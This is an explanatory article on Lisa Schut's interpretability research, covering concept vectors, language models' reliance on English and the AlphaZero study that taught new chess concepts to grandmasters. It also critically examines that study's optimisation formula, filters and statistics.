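# Lisa Schut's work on concept discovery in AlphaZero and semantic entropy probes

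## Who Lisa Schut is and what she thinks interpretability is for

Lisa Schut is a machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, which tries to explain what a model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. She led a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind trained entirely through games against itself, and taught them to grandmasters. She also co-authored a method for detecting when a language model makes things up. In both projects, the researchers extracted information from the inner layers of a neural network, assuming that it has a simple geometric form there.

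Schut holds two master's degrees from Oxford, in statistics and in computer science. She stayed for a doctorate from 2020 to 2025 under Yarin Gal in OATML, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group. Her OATML profile page, *Lisa Schut*, lists internships with Been Kim at Google Brain and Ulrich Paquet at DeepMind, and a visit to the lab of Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton. She also played for the Dutch women's Olympic chess team, which proved useful for the AlphaZero study. DeepMind paid for part of her doctorate, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis is a co-author of that study. OATML now lists her as an alumna and doesn't give a later post.

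### Hidden states, concept vectors and linear probes

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, known as the hidden state or activation, and passes it to the next layer. A hidden state may hold thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning a person could name. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by letting several features share the same numbers.

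Researchers therefore look for concept vectors, which are directions in the space of hidden states that they take to represent single concepts. Suppose an image network has hidden states of only three numbers, and the concept vector for "striped" is (2, −1, 0). The dot product measures how strongly a hidden state points in that direction, and is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A photograph of a zebra with the hidden state (3, 1, 5) scores 2×3 − 1×1 + 0×5 = 5. A photograph of a horse with the hidden state (1, 4, 5) scores 2 − 4 + 0 = −2. If the threshold is zero, only the zebra counts as striped.

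The vector comes from a linear probe. The researcher collects inputs that contain the concept and inputs that lack it, runs them through the network, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups of hidden states with a flat boundary. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the technique in 2018 under the name "concept activation vector".

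All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode each concept as a direction. Schut adopts the hypothesis in her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), because it has worked well in practice, but it may not hold for every concept. She suggests that a concept's meaning may change with context, in which case it might be better to treat the concept as a function that gives a different vector for each input.

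### Interpretability as a tool

Researchers have defined interpretability in several ways, including as a user's ability to correctly predict a method's results and as the ability to present a model in terms that a human understands. Schut treats interpretability as a tool and judges an explanation by how well it serves a given purpose, rather than choosing one of these definitions.

Her reason is that the qualities people want from an explanation conflict. An adversarial example, for instance, is an input with a tiny alteration that flips a classifier's output. In a sense it explains the classifier very well, since it identifies a change that matters. But people often cannot see the change, so they learn little from it. An explanation they could follow might have to simplify the computation so much that it becomes inaccurate.

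Which quality to compromise on depends on what the explanation is for. In safety work, Schut puts faithfulness first, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does internally, because someone trying to detect harmful or deceptive behaviour needs to know the mechanism that produces it. A medical researcher who uses a model to look for markers of a disease wants to learn about the disease itself. In that case, Schut is willing to accept some departure from the model's internals if the explanation captures the real causes. But the reason for trusting the model was that it predicted well, and that gives less reason to trust an explanation that departs from it. Such an explanation needs other evidence, such as a laboratory experiment or, in chess, better moves.

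Schut explains knowledge discovery with a diagram adapted from Been Kim, in which two overlapping circles represent human knowledge (H) and the machine's knowledge (M). Earlier researchers who found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero were studying the overlap. Schut is looking for M−H, the knowledge only the machine has, because moving any of it into H would extend what people know.

Schut raises two difficulties that the diagram doesn't show. A machine may beat people simply because it calculates more, in which case there may be no new idea to extract. Some of M−H may also be beyond human understanding.

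The field's older, more ambitious aim was to explain networks completely. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued it by trying to decompose networks into understandable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that the team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Smith and seven co-authors had described a similar turn at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Schut also emphasizes usefulness, but she cares most about using interpretability for discovery, and she asks for less faithfulness there than safety work requires.

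### Four steps, and why one is not enough

Schut divides the work into four steps. The first is to state what the explanation must do and for whom. Someone refused a loan needs to know what they can change, while an engineer looking for a fault may find a list of neurons sufficient.

Next the researcher looks for the concept. Schut mostly does this by assembling two sets of inputs that differ in one respect and comparing how the model handles them.

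The third step is to verify that the model uses the concept, usually by altering the hidden state and watching the output. In the earlier example, adding the "striped" vector (2, −1, 0) to the horse's hidden state (1, 4, 5) gives (3, 3, 5), which raises its dot product with the vector from −2 to 3. If the network then rates "zebra" as more likely, the direction affects its output. If nothing changes, the probe may have found something the network doesn't use in its decision.

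Last, the researcher puts the concept into a form people can understand. Schut mainly uses examples, because people learn well from them. Describing the concept in words is riskier, since a model may encode a useful idea that no language has a word for.

Schut argues that a network can encode a concept without using it. She cites a known theorem that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n data points in d dimensions. Given 1,000 hidden states of 500 numbers each, a two-layer decoder with 2,500 weights could therefore "find" any concept, even one whose labels the researcher had assigned by tossing coins. The network under study need not have learned anything, and researchers have decoded concepts from untrained networks.

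The theorem is less damaging to linear probes than this may suggest. A linear probe is much weaker than a two-layer decoder, and a decoder that had memorised coin tosses would fail on new examples. Still, even an untrained network preserves a good deal of information about its input, and a probe can use that information to pass a test on new examples. A probe's success shows that the information is present, and the verification step tests whether the network's output depends on it.

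Verification can fail too. If the researcher pushes a hidden state too far, it no longer resembles anything from training, and the output means little. A network may also have backup mechanisms, so removing an important feature can appear to have no effect. For these reasons, Schut describes the whole process as hypothesis testing. Each step produces some false positives, but a claim that passes several partly independent checks is less likely to be an artefact. As an invented example, if two checks each let through 20% of false concepts and their errors were independent, only 4% would pass both. More would pass if both checks relied on the same badly chosen examples.

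Schut thinks researchers can skip checking whether a model relies on a concept when they want new insights for people, since the concept may be useful to people either way.

Schut also warns against what she calls metric hacking, in which a researcher defines a desirable property, invents a metric for it, and then reports that their own method scores well. Such a result may show only that the metric suits the method. The warning applies to her own work too, since the AlphaZero study filters its candidate concepts by novelty and teachability, two scores that she and her colleagues devised.

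### What a concept vector can get wrong

Schut worked with Angus Nicolson, Alison Noble and Gal on *Explaining Explainability* (2025), which examines concept activation vectors. They built Elements, a set of artificial images containing shapes of various colours and textures. They chose which combinations made up each class, so they knew which concepts ought to matter.

Their experiments measure a concept's influence with a standard score, the share of images in a class for which a small step along the concept vector raises the network's output for that class.

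One problem is entanglement, where a vector for one concept also responds to another. Schut reports three versions of the experiment. When colour and shape varied independently, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not notably similar. When every red object was a triangle, but triangles also came in other colours, the two vectors were somewhat similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, the vectors were about as similar as two separately trained vectors for the same concept.

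This distorts the influence score. In the version where all red objects were triangles, "red" scored highly for the class of striped triangles, although that class is not defined by colour. The network classified about 95% of the striped triangles correctly, and Schut concludes that it probably did not rely on red. That seems too quick, because if red objects were always triangles in the test images as well, a network could treat red as a sign of a triangle and lose no accuracy. The score cannot distinguish such a network from one that ignores red. A partial remedy is to add red objects to the "triangle" probe's negative examples and see whether the probe still works.

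Vectors for the same concept also behave differently from layer to layer. Many networks apply a function called ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Adding 1 to an entry of 3 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an entry of −3 leaves it at 0, so no fixed vector in the later layer can reproduce both effects.

The practical consequences are awkward. In Elements, probes detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer, yet the score for "cross" implied a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in another. The team saw something similar in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on photographs. Probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in all the layers they tested. In one late layer, stripes appeared to favour the classes tiger and leopard; in earlier layers they appeared to make no difference.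 (Leopards have spots, so the vector may have stood for something broader than stripes.)

A vector can also depend on location. When the striped examples had stripes only on the left, the resulting vector stood for "stripes on the left". Schut and her co-authors compared left and right vectors to test whether a network's response depends on where a pattern appears.

The high probe accuracies are consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, and the paper does not refute it. The paper does undermine the practice of training one vector in one layer and assuming that it represents the concept it is labelled with.

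### Do language models work in English?

The hypothesis also underlies *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), which Schut wrote with Gal and Sebastian Farquhar. Large language models (LLMs) are networks that generate text piece by piece. The researchers wanted to know whether these models represent concepts in a form common to all languages, in the language of the prompt, or in something close to English, which dominates the training text.

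They studied four open models from 2024 in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They first used the logit lens, which takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the operation that normally turns the final hidden state into a word. While Llama-3.1-70B was writing a French sentence about a boat, the inner layers decoded to the English words for water, lake and sun before the French nouns appeared. Small grammatical words such as "le" and "du" were not preceded by English equivalents.

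Schut and her co-authors had each model generate 720 sentences and counted how often a word's English equivalent turned up in the inner layers:

| Model | Languages in training | Words with an English equivalent inside |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-27b | 1 | 70% |

The effect was strongest for nouns and verbs. Words with the same spelling in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, account for part of the count. The ranking fits the idea that more varied training data makes a model less dependent on English, although four models are a small sample. Schut also suggests that smaller models rely on English more, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and the lowest figure of the four.

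To test whether these representations influence the output, the team tried steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model writes. They used 72 target words with ten prompts each. For the Dutch prompt "Ze had een" ("She had a"), they tried to make the model continue with "slecht" ("bad"). One vector came from the difference between ten sentences containing "bad" and ten containing "good", and another pushed the output towards Dutch. An attempt counted as a success only if the text was on topic, fluent and free of repetition. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the target language. Schut argues that if concepts had a truly language-neutral representation, vectors from every language should have worked about equally well.

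Another possible reading is that the models may simply process English text better, and so yield cleaner vectors from it, even if the underlying concepts are language-neutral. A further experiment gives this some support. When the researchers blended the hidden states for one fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada, the model generally stayed accurate and only the language of its answer changed, as one would expect if the model stored the fact and the language separately.

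Schut still favours the English-centred account, but she concedes that it is hard to tell a model that "thinks" in English from one that merely reads and writes English best. She points to other researchers' test of what a model's concepts contain. Pumpkins are typically green in Japan and orange in English-speaking countries, so the colour a model gives for a pumpkin suggests which culture's concept it has learned. The researchers' results also indicated a bias towards English.

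## How the AlphaZero study finds new chess concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues compute thousands of candidate concept vectors from AlphaZero's own games, then discard most of them with two filters, one for teachability and one for novelty. They first presented this work in an October 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. PNAS published a revised version in March 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which moves the tests on known concepts to an appendix. Schut also presents the work in a chapter of her thesis. The method is essentially the same in all three.

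### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position, its recent history and details such as castling rights, and it has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the result on a scale from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (that player wins). The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses both outputs to look ahead. It follows one line of moves after another from the current position, and at each step it takes the move with the highest total of Q + U. Q is the average value the search has found beyond that move so far, and U is a bonus that encourages exploration:

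U = C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and C is a factor that grows slowly with N. With C = 1 and N = 100, a move with P = 0.5 has a bonus of 5 if the search has never tried it and 0.5 after nine tries. The network estimates the value of the position at the end of each line, and the search uses that estimate to update the averages for all the moves that led there. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move the search has visited most.

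The network starts with random weights. As AlphaZero plays against itself, training brings its policy closer to the moves the search prefers and its value estimates closer to the results of the games.

### Why labels are not enough

The network learns many ordinary chess concepts without training on human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes on positions from human games. Some of their labels came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program that scores features such as king safety and threats. Others came from 116 functions the team wrote, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops. The probes recovered many of these concepts from the trained network. They often did poorly on an untrained network, so they weren't simply picking up information that was explicit in the input.

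A probe needs labels, though, and people can only label concepts they already have. McGrath and colleagues found that probe accuracy typically stopped rising by about the tenth of the network's roughly twenty layers. They inferred that the later layers either select moves or compute features that weren't on their list of concepts. When they decomposed the hidden states without labels, most of the components in later layers remained unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report a similar pattern in a different chess network. Early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and deeper layers with only 50–65%.

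Schut's team therefore took its labels from AlphaZero's search, which already sorts lines of play into better and worse ones.

### Positions where two versions disagree

The team had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. They started the games from a wide range of standard openings because the trained program always plays the same way on fixed hardware and would otherwise have repeated one game. They then compared two versions from the end of training that were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Schut says in her thesis that a 75-point lead means an expected score of 0.68, counting a draw as half a win, but the standard Elo formula gives about 0.61.

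Both versions of AlphaZero were stronger than any human. The team kept only positions where the two policies ranked different moves first and the difference changed the stronger version's evaluation, which left 3,974 positions.

The idea is that AlphaZero learned whatever separates the two versions late in training, when it was already past human level. This is a sensible place to look for new concepts, but AlphaZero may also learn familiar ones late. McGrath and colleagues found that its development doesn't retrace human chess history. AlphaZero began by giving all opening moves similar weight and then narrowed its choices, while recorded human play began with a strong preference for one first move and broadened over the centuries.

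### From a choice of plan to a concept vector

Schut distinguishes static concepts, which can be seen in a single position, from dynamic concepts, which require a sequence of positions. In driving, being on a highway is static and accelerating is dynamic. The team looks only for new dynamic concepts, because they assume that a good plan is based on an idea and that similar plans share ideas.

For each position, the team ran Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and took the chosen rollout, which is the line of play AlphaZero rates best. They compared it with inferior rollouts from the same search tree, which had lower values or fewer visits. Some of these left the chosen line at the first move, and others left it later. The team ignored pairs with similar values and visit counts, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

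Let z⁺ be the hidden state at some depth of the chosen rollout, and z⁻ the hidden state at the same depth of an inferior one. The team then looks for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every depth, for every inferior rollout

The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it tends to set most entries to zero. The team uses this to apply its definition of a concept as a "unit of knowledge", which should contain nothing irrelevant.

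In an invented example, each hidden state has two numbers and the rollouts are two moves deep. The chosen rollout passes through (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the inferior one through (1, 2) and (1, 1). Subtracting the inferior states from the chosen ones gives (2, −1) and (3, 1), and v must have a dot product of at least zero with both.

- (0, 1) fails, because its dot product with (2, −1) is −1.
- (1, 1) passes, with dot products of 1 and 4, and has an L1 norm of 2.
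- (1, 0) passes, with dot products of 2 and 3, and has an L1 norm of 1.

So (1, 0) beats (1, 1), and it picks out the number that is higher throughout the better plan.

But (0.5, 0) also satisfies every inequality and has a smaller norm. So does (0, 0), because 0 ≥ 0, and it has the smallest norm possible. The solution to the problem as printed is therefore always the zero vector, which represents no concept.

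A common remedy is to require v·z⁺ to exceed v·z⁻ by at least 1, which gives (0.5, 0) in the example. Schut and colleagues state no such margin in the preprint or its appendices, and mention only a standard solver. The PNAS article and the thesis chapter print the same inequality. The team must have excluded the zero vector somehow, because it would pass every test of these inequalities and some of their vectors fail. But not knowing how they did so makes the work harder to repeat, and DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games.

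The team also allows for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. For these they reverse the inequality, which gives the same vector with its sign flipped.

A bigger concern is that the inequalities are easy to satisfy. A hidden state in layer 19, the last before the network splits into policy and value branches, has 16,384 numbers. Comparing a rollout ten moves deep with five inferior ones gives at most 50 inequalities. With so few inequalities, some vector will almost always fit, whether or not it corresponds to a concept AlphaZero has learned. Adding more inferior rollouts rules out some of these vectors. Even so, Schut and colleagues expect many of the remaining vectors to represent known concepts or apply to only one position, and they rely on the filters to remove them.

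### Does the method recover known concepts?

The team first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. They computed each vector from 80% of the examples (90% in one passage of the preprint) and checked how often the inequalities held on the rest. Schut reports these shares:

| Known concepts | Layer 19 | Layer 20 (value) | Layer 21 (value) | Layer 23 (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
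| Pieces on the board | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Stockfish concepts | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Strategic puzzles | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Openings | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |

A random direction would put about half of all pairs in the right order, so the Stockfish figures are only about halfway between chance and a perfect score. The strategic puzzles matter most because they test dynamic concepts that take some chess skill, whereas pieces and openings are much easier to recognise.

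The method also needs little data, which matters because each new concept starts from a single position and its search tree. For the pieces, the method often came close to full accuracy with ten examples, and Schut reports similar results for the puzzles.

To see whether AlphaZero uses the concepts, the team amplified them, which is a form of the steering that Schut later applied to language models. They replaced a hidden state z with

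(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

where ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the ordinary lengths of the vectors, α sets how much of the original to replace, and β scales the concept vector. The best value of β was 0.01. With α = 0.5, the formula halves the hidden state and adds a concept vector 1% as long as what is left.

The strategic puzzles come in themed sets of 100, each with accepted solutions. Amplifying a theme's vector could raise the share of its puzzles that AlphaZero's policy solved, and the vectors with the best held-out scores raised it most. Schut compares the results with unaltered play. A random vector of the same length would also have been a useful control, because amplification shrinks the hidden state, which might change the chosen move by itself. But the shrinkage is the same for vectors with high and low scores, so it can't easily explain why the high-scoring ones helped more.

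This evidence supports the method for concepts people already know. The amplification test can't be used on a newly discovered concept, because it needs puzzles with known solutions for each theme and no such puzzles exist for a new concept.

### Filtering for teachability

The team asked whether another program could learn from the new vectors. They searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for each concept's prototypes, the positions that exemplify it. A position qualified if the concept vector v satisfied v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every depth, where z⁺ comes from AlphaZero's chosen rollout and z⁻ from an inferior one.

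For each concept, the student was the latest saved version of AlphaZero whose preferred move matched the final version's on fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. This student had learned to play chess but rarely chose the moves that go with the concept.

The team split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. They trained the student on the training set to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between its policy and AlphaZero's. The student therefore learned from AlphaZero's probabilities for all the moves, not just from the best move. Training ran for 50 passes through the data, according to the thesis and the main text of the preprint, though an appendix to the preprint gives 5. The team then counted how often the student and AlphaZero had the same top move on the test set.

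As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since almost any lesson from a much stronger player should help. They improved much less. Schut and colleagues estimate that a student would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 further iterations of self-play to do as well on the prototypes. In her thesis, Schut puts the upper end at 100,000, although her plots show matching versions as late as 256,000.

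The students were weak players, however. In the published examples, the student is AlphaZero after 16,000 training iterations. When McGrath and colleagues tested a version from the same stage against one from 32,000 iterations, it lost all 100 games. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of their paper, judged that the earlier version only roughly captured the value of the pieces. A student this weak can improve a great deal by learning ordinary chess ideas.

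Students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better than students trained on random positions, even when the test positions were random. The prototypes are evidently good training material, but some of what students learn from them is how to play better chess in general rather than one particular idea.

This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20% threshold. If they mean that literally, most vectors were removed because no saved version was a suitable student, not because a student failed to learn. About 190 vectors would have remained if each of the 3,974 positions produced one vector in each of the two layers the team searched.

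### Filtering for novelty

The team chose those two layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through the network and computed the rank of the resulting hidden states, which is the number of independent directions they span. For example, the hidden states (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the first two point in the same direction.

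| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, so Schut and colleagues searched those layers for new concepts. They regard the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. They argue that a greater variety of positions can't explain it, because the input ranks for the two sets of games are nearly equal and the rank for human games is slightly higher.

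That argument isn't conclusive. Two collections of positions can have similar input ranks because they put the same pieces on the same squares, even if one combines the pieces in many more ways. The network also learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may draw finer distinctions among positions of that kind. And a rank only counts directions, so it doesn't identify the extra ones or show that any of them is a useful idea.

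The filter scores one concept vector at a time. Singular value decomposition gives a list of perpendicular directions for each set of games, ordered by how much of the variation they account for, largest first. The team rebuilds the concept vector as closely as possible from the first k directions of each list separately. The novelty score is the squared error with the human directions minus the squared error with AlphaZero's.

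Suppose the concept vector is (1, 2, 2), the leading human direction is (1, 0, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1, 0). With k = 1, the human direction can rebuild only the first entry, which leaves an error of 2² + 2² = 8. AlphaZero's direction can rebuild only the second and leaves 1² + 2² = 5, so the score is 3. The team repeats the calculation for several values of k and keeps a vector only if the score is positive every time. (The published formula takes its directions from the wrong part of the decomposition. They would have one entry per position, 17,184 in all, and could not add up to a vector of 16,384. This is probably a slip in the notation.)

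The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teachability test. On the same assumption as before, about 140 were left.

A vector counts as "novel" if it fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a sample of grandmaster games, with AlphaZero's network encoding both. This is a much weaker property than being unknown to humans. Grandmasters may know an idea but seldom play it, because it is risky or because the right positions rarely arise. The filter also sets no minimum score, so a tiny advantage is enough if it holds for every k. The team derived the vectors from AlphaZero's games, which biases the comparison toward those games, though the filter still rejected more than a quarter of the vectors.

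The filter could also wrongly throw out an idea that nobody knows. A position from a human game may contain an opportunity that neither player noticed, and the network encodes the position, not what the players understood.

Schut and colleagues chose this measure because asking people whether a concept is new is subjective. At a general level, almost any complex idea resembles a known one, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage, yet its use in a particular kind of position may still be new. Describing the idea in words would make it sound more familiar, and the method doesn't produce descriptions anyway. These are good reasons to want a number, but this one measures games, so grandmasters' reactions to the prototypes are better evidence of what people know.

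Schut and her colleagues also acknowledge that they searched only two layers, and only for sparse linear vectors, so they would miss any concept that AlphaZero encodes in another way. They also note that they look for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may combine several, so the vector could be a blend, like the vectors for "red" and "triangle" in Schut's work on artificial images.

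## What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's concepts

In the last test of the concepts, Schut and her colleagues tried to teach 13 of them, about a tenth of those that had passed both filters, to four of the world's strongest chess players. The four, whom they thank by name in the preprint, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All are grandmasters who hold or have held a world championship title. One had an Elo rating between 2600 and 2700, and the other three were between 2700 and 2800. The published results don't link names to scores.

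### Solve, study, solve again

The experiment had three phases. In the first, each player had two hours to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, writing down a move and their thoughts about the position. In the second, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's answers to the same puzzles. In the third, they had another two hours to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

AlphaZero's answers showed its preferred line of play and a few alternatives it had explored. The team gave no verbal explanations and didn't label the concepts, so the players had to work out what the puzzles had in common. They had about four or five minutes per puzzle.

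A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, unless their comments showed that they had chosen it for a wrong reason. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases, so the third wasn't systematically easier. But with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other by chance.

### The scores

| Player | Before studying AlphaZero's answers | After |
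|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Added up, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. Player 1 accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles, and player 4 solved just one more than before. (The PNAS article prints player 4's second score as 7 out of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points beside it fits 7 out of 16.)

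Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept (11 puzzles across 13 concepts), with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant.

This standard error, an estimate of how far the average may be off by chance, looks too small. Two concepts lost at least one puzzle each, so the eight that improved must have gained at least 13 between them. The most even split of 13 is five gains of two puzzles and three gains of one. Even with that split, the usual formula gives 0.32 (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of concepts).

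The main text of the PNAS article doesn't explain the calculation, and the team withholds individual answers to protect the players' privacy. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still be significant at the 5% level, though a less even spread could change that. A cruder check is to count how many concepts' scores rose. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time. Both calculations also treat the 13 concepts as independent, although only four people supplied the answers. The players probably did improve, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

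### One pawn, one square

In one of the first-phase puzzles, the grandmaster brought White's bishop into play by moving it straight to e3, a good square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead (9.Bg5), where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. This gives White the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is one square further forward.

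That square matters a few moves later, in a line where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after the trade if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is lost if the pawn is still on h7. Players usually value a queen at 9 points and the two smaller pieces at 6 together, so by that count it looks like a bad trade either way.

After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained that the pawn on h6 weakens Black's counterattack and gives White's pawns a target. This player had solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third.

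It is less clear that the player learned a new concept. Provoking a pawn move to create a weakness is a familiar idea, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They consider its combination with a queen sacrifice for long-term advantage to be new, but the sacrifice occurs only in a side line. In AlphaZero's main line, Black exchanges knights first, and White ends up slightly better without giving up the queen.

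A Lichess blogger raises a related doubt in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. The blogger argues that strong players often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. They may also find it harder to weigh several ideas than to think of them. On this view, the grandmaster already knew AlphaZero's concepts but couldn't calculate as well as it does.

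The other puzzles for this concept don't resolve the question. In one, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that stops an enemy knight from advancing and prepares to push a pawn in front of White's own king. The two that the player solved in the third phase involve bishop moves, one that ties an enemy rook to the defence of a pawn and another that discourages a pawn advance. Schut describes the shared idea as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. That description would fit much of strong chess, and she concedes that the exact common element may not be clear.

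### A concept that didn't transfer

Another concept involves having less material but more space, meaning room for one's pieces behind advanced pawns. In the first phase, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn push on the side where White was attacking, but missed the queen manoeuvre that followed.

In the third phase, the same player considered AlphaZero's move, another pawn push, and rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. AlphaZero evaluates the rook as badly placed after that move and keeps pushing the pawn to weaken Black's position.

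Schut concludes that the player did not learn the concept. She suggests that people give more weight to material and king safety, and that this concept may take more examples to learn. However, the two puzzles she describes are weak evidence that the player failed to learn, just as a gain of two puzzles is weak evidence of learning.

### Relating new concepts to named ones

To get some idea of what the new vectors mean, the team built a graph that links them to concepts people have already named. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word "gezellig", which has no English equivalent, with words like "warmth" and "fun".

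The team measured how strongly each concept was present in 2,000 positions. For a concept that unfolds over several moves, they added up the concept vector's dot products with the hidden states along AlphaZero's chosen line. They then used regression to predict one concept's strength from the strengths of others, and drew an arrow wherever a coefficient was significant at the 5% level. They ran the regressions in both directions because a new concept may help predict a named one without the reverse being true.

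The concept behind the bishop puzzle has a positive arrow to White's space, and a negative arrow runs from White's space back to the concept. Schut interprets this to mean that the plan gains space and that White has more reason to pursue it when space is short. The concept that didn't transfer has a negative arrow to king safety, which fits positions where AlphaZero advances the pawns around its king or leaves the king in the centre.

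These explanations are plausible, but the team came up with them after seeing the arrows. The graph is also crowded, with 29% of all possible arrows present. In a test at the 5% level, about one in twenty unrelated pairs would get an arrow, so some arrows are probably accidental.

Schut also checked the graph in another way. She trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on the prototypes of one concept and tested it on others. It improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, even after she allowed for some concepts being easier to learn. This is better evidence that the links are meaningful, though she shows results for only two concepts. The test also doesn't give a description that a player could use during a game.

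### Other reasons the scores could rise

The experiment had no control for general learning. The grandmasters never took a test on concepts they hadn't studied, and no second group spent the hour on random AlphaZero positions. The teachability test on weaker versions of AlphaZero did include a comparison with random positions.

The players may therefore have learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, or only that the obvious move in these puzzles was often wrong. Schut replies in her thesis that top players already work extensively with chess programs, so they had little of this kind left to learn. Kramnik had also co-written earlier research on AlphaZero. But experience with chess programs wouldn't have told the players how the experimenters chose these puzzles, and anyone could learn that from an hour of feedback.

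Schut also argues that general learning from a superhuman program would be a good outcome in itself. That is true, but people can already learn from AlphaZero without concept vectors. Sadler and Regan analysed its ideas in their 2019 book *Game Changer*, and other researchers have asked whether human players adopted them. If the concepts add something, players who study them should improve more than players who spend the same time studying AlphaZero's games.

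Another problem is that the scoring counts only AlphaZero's move as correct. The team kept positions in which a second move was nearly as good, because removing them would have left mostly tactical puzzles. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved its rook, while the grandmaster wanted to move the rook to a different square or move the king. Schut considers this puzzle a failure of the selection method because several moves were viable.

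The rule can also understate what the grandmasters learned. They often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their third-phase comments but then played something else, and Schut suspects that they fell back on familiar strategies. Nor does a matching first move guarantee that the player understood the plan. One player found the right knight move but missed the knight retreat that AlphaZero planned two moves later. A strong chess program could instead measure how much each answer improved or damaged the position, which would help show whether the grandmasters were playing better or only imitating AlphaZero more closely.

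Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions about human learning need a larger study. Another team could run that study without access to AlphaZero, since the supporting information includes all the puzzles from the human experiment. With new players, the team could also add a control group, which the original experiment lacked.

### How AlphaZero's priorities differ

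Human players learn rules of thumb, such as controlling the centre, developing their pieces and getting the king to safety. Schut thinks these rules lead players to dismiss some ideas before examining them. AlphaZero learned without these rules. It gives less weight to material than human players do and more to space and active pieces, and it switches readily from one side of the board to the other.

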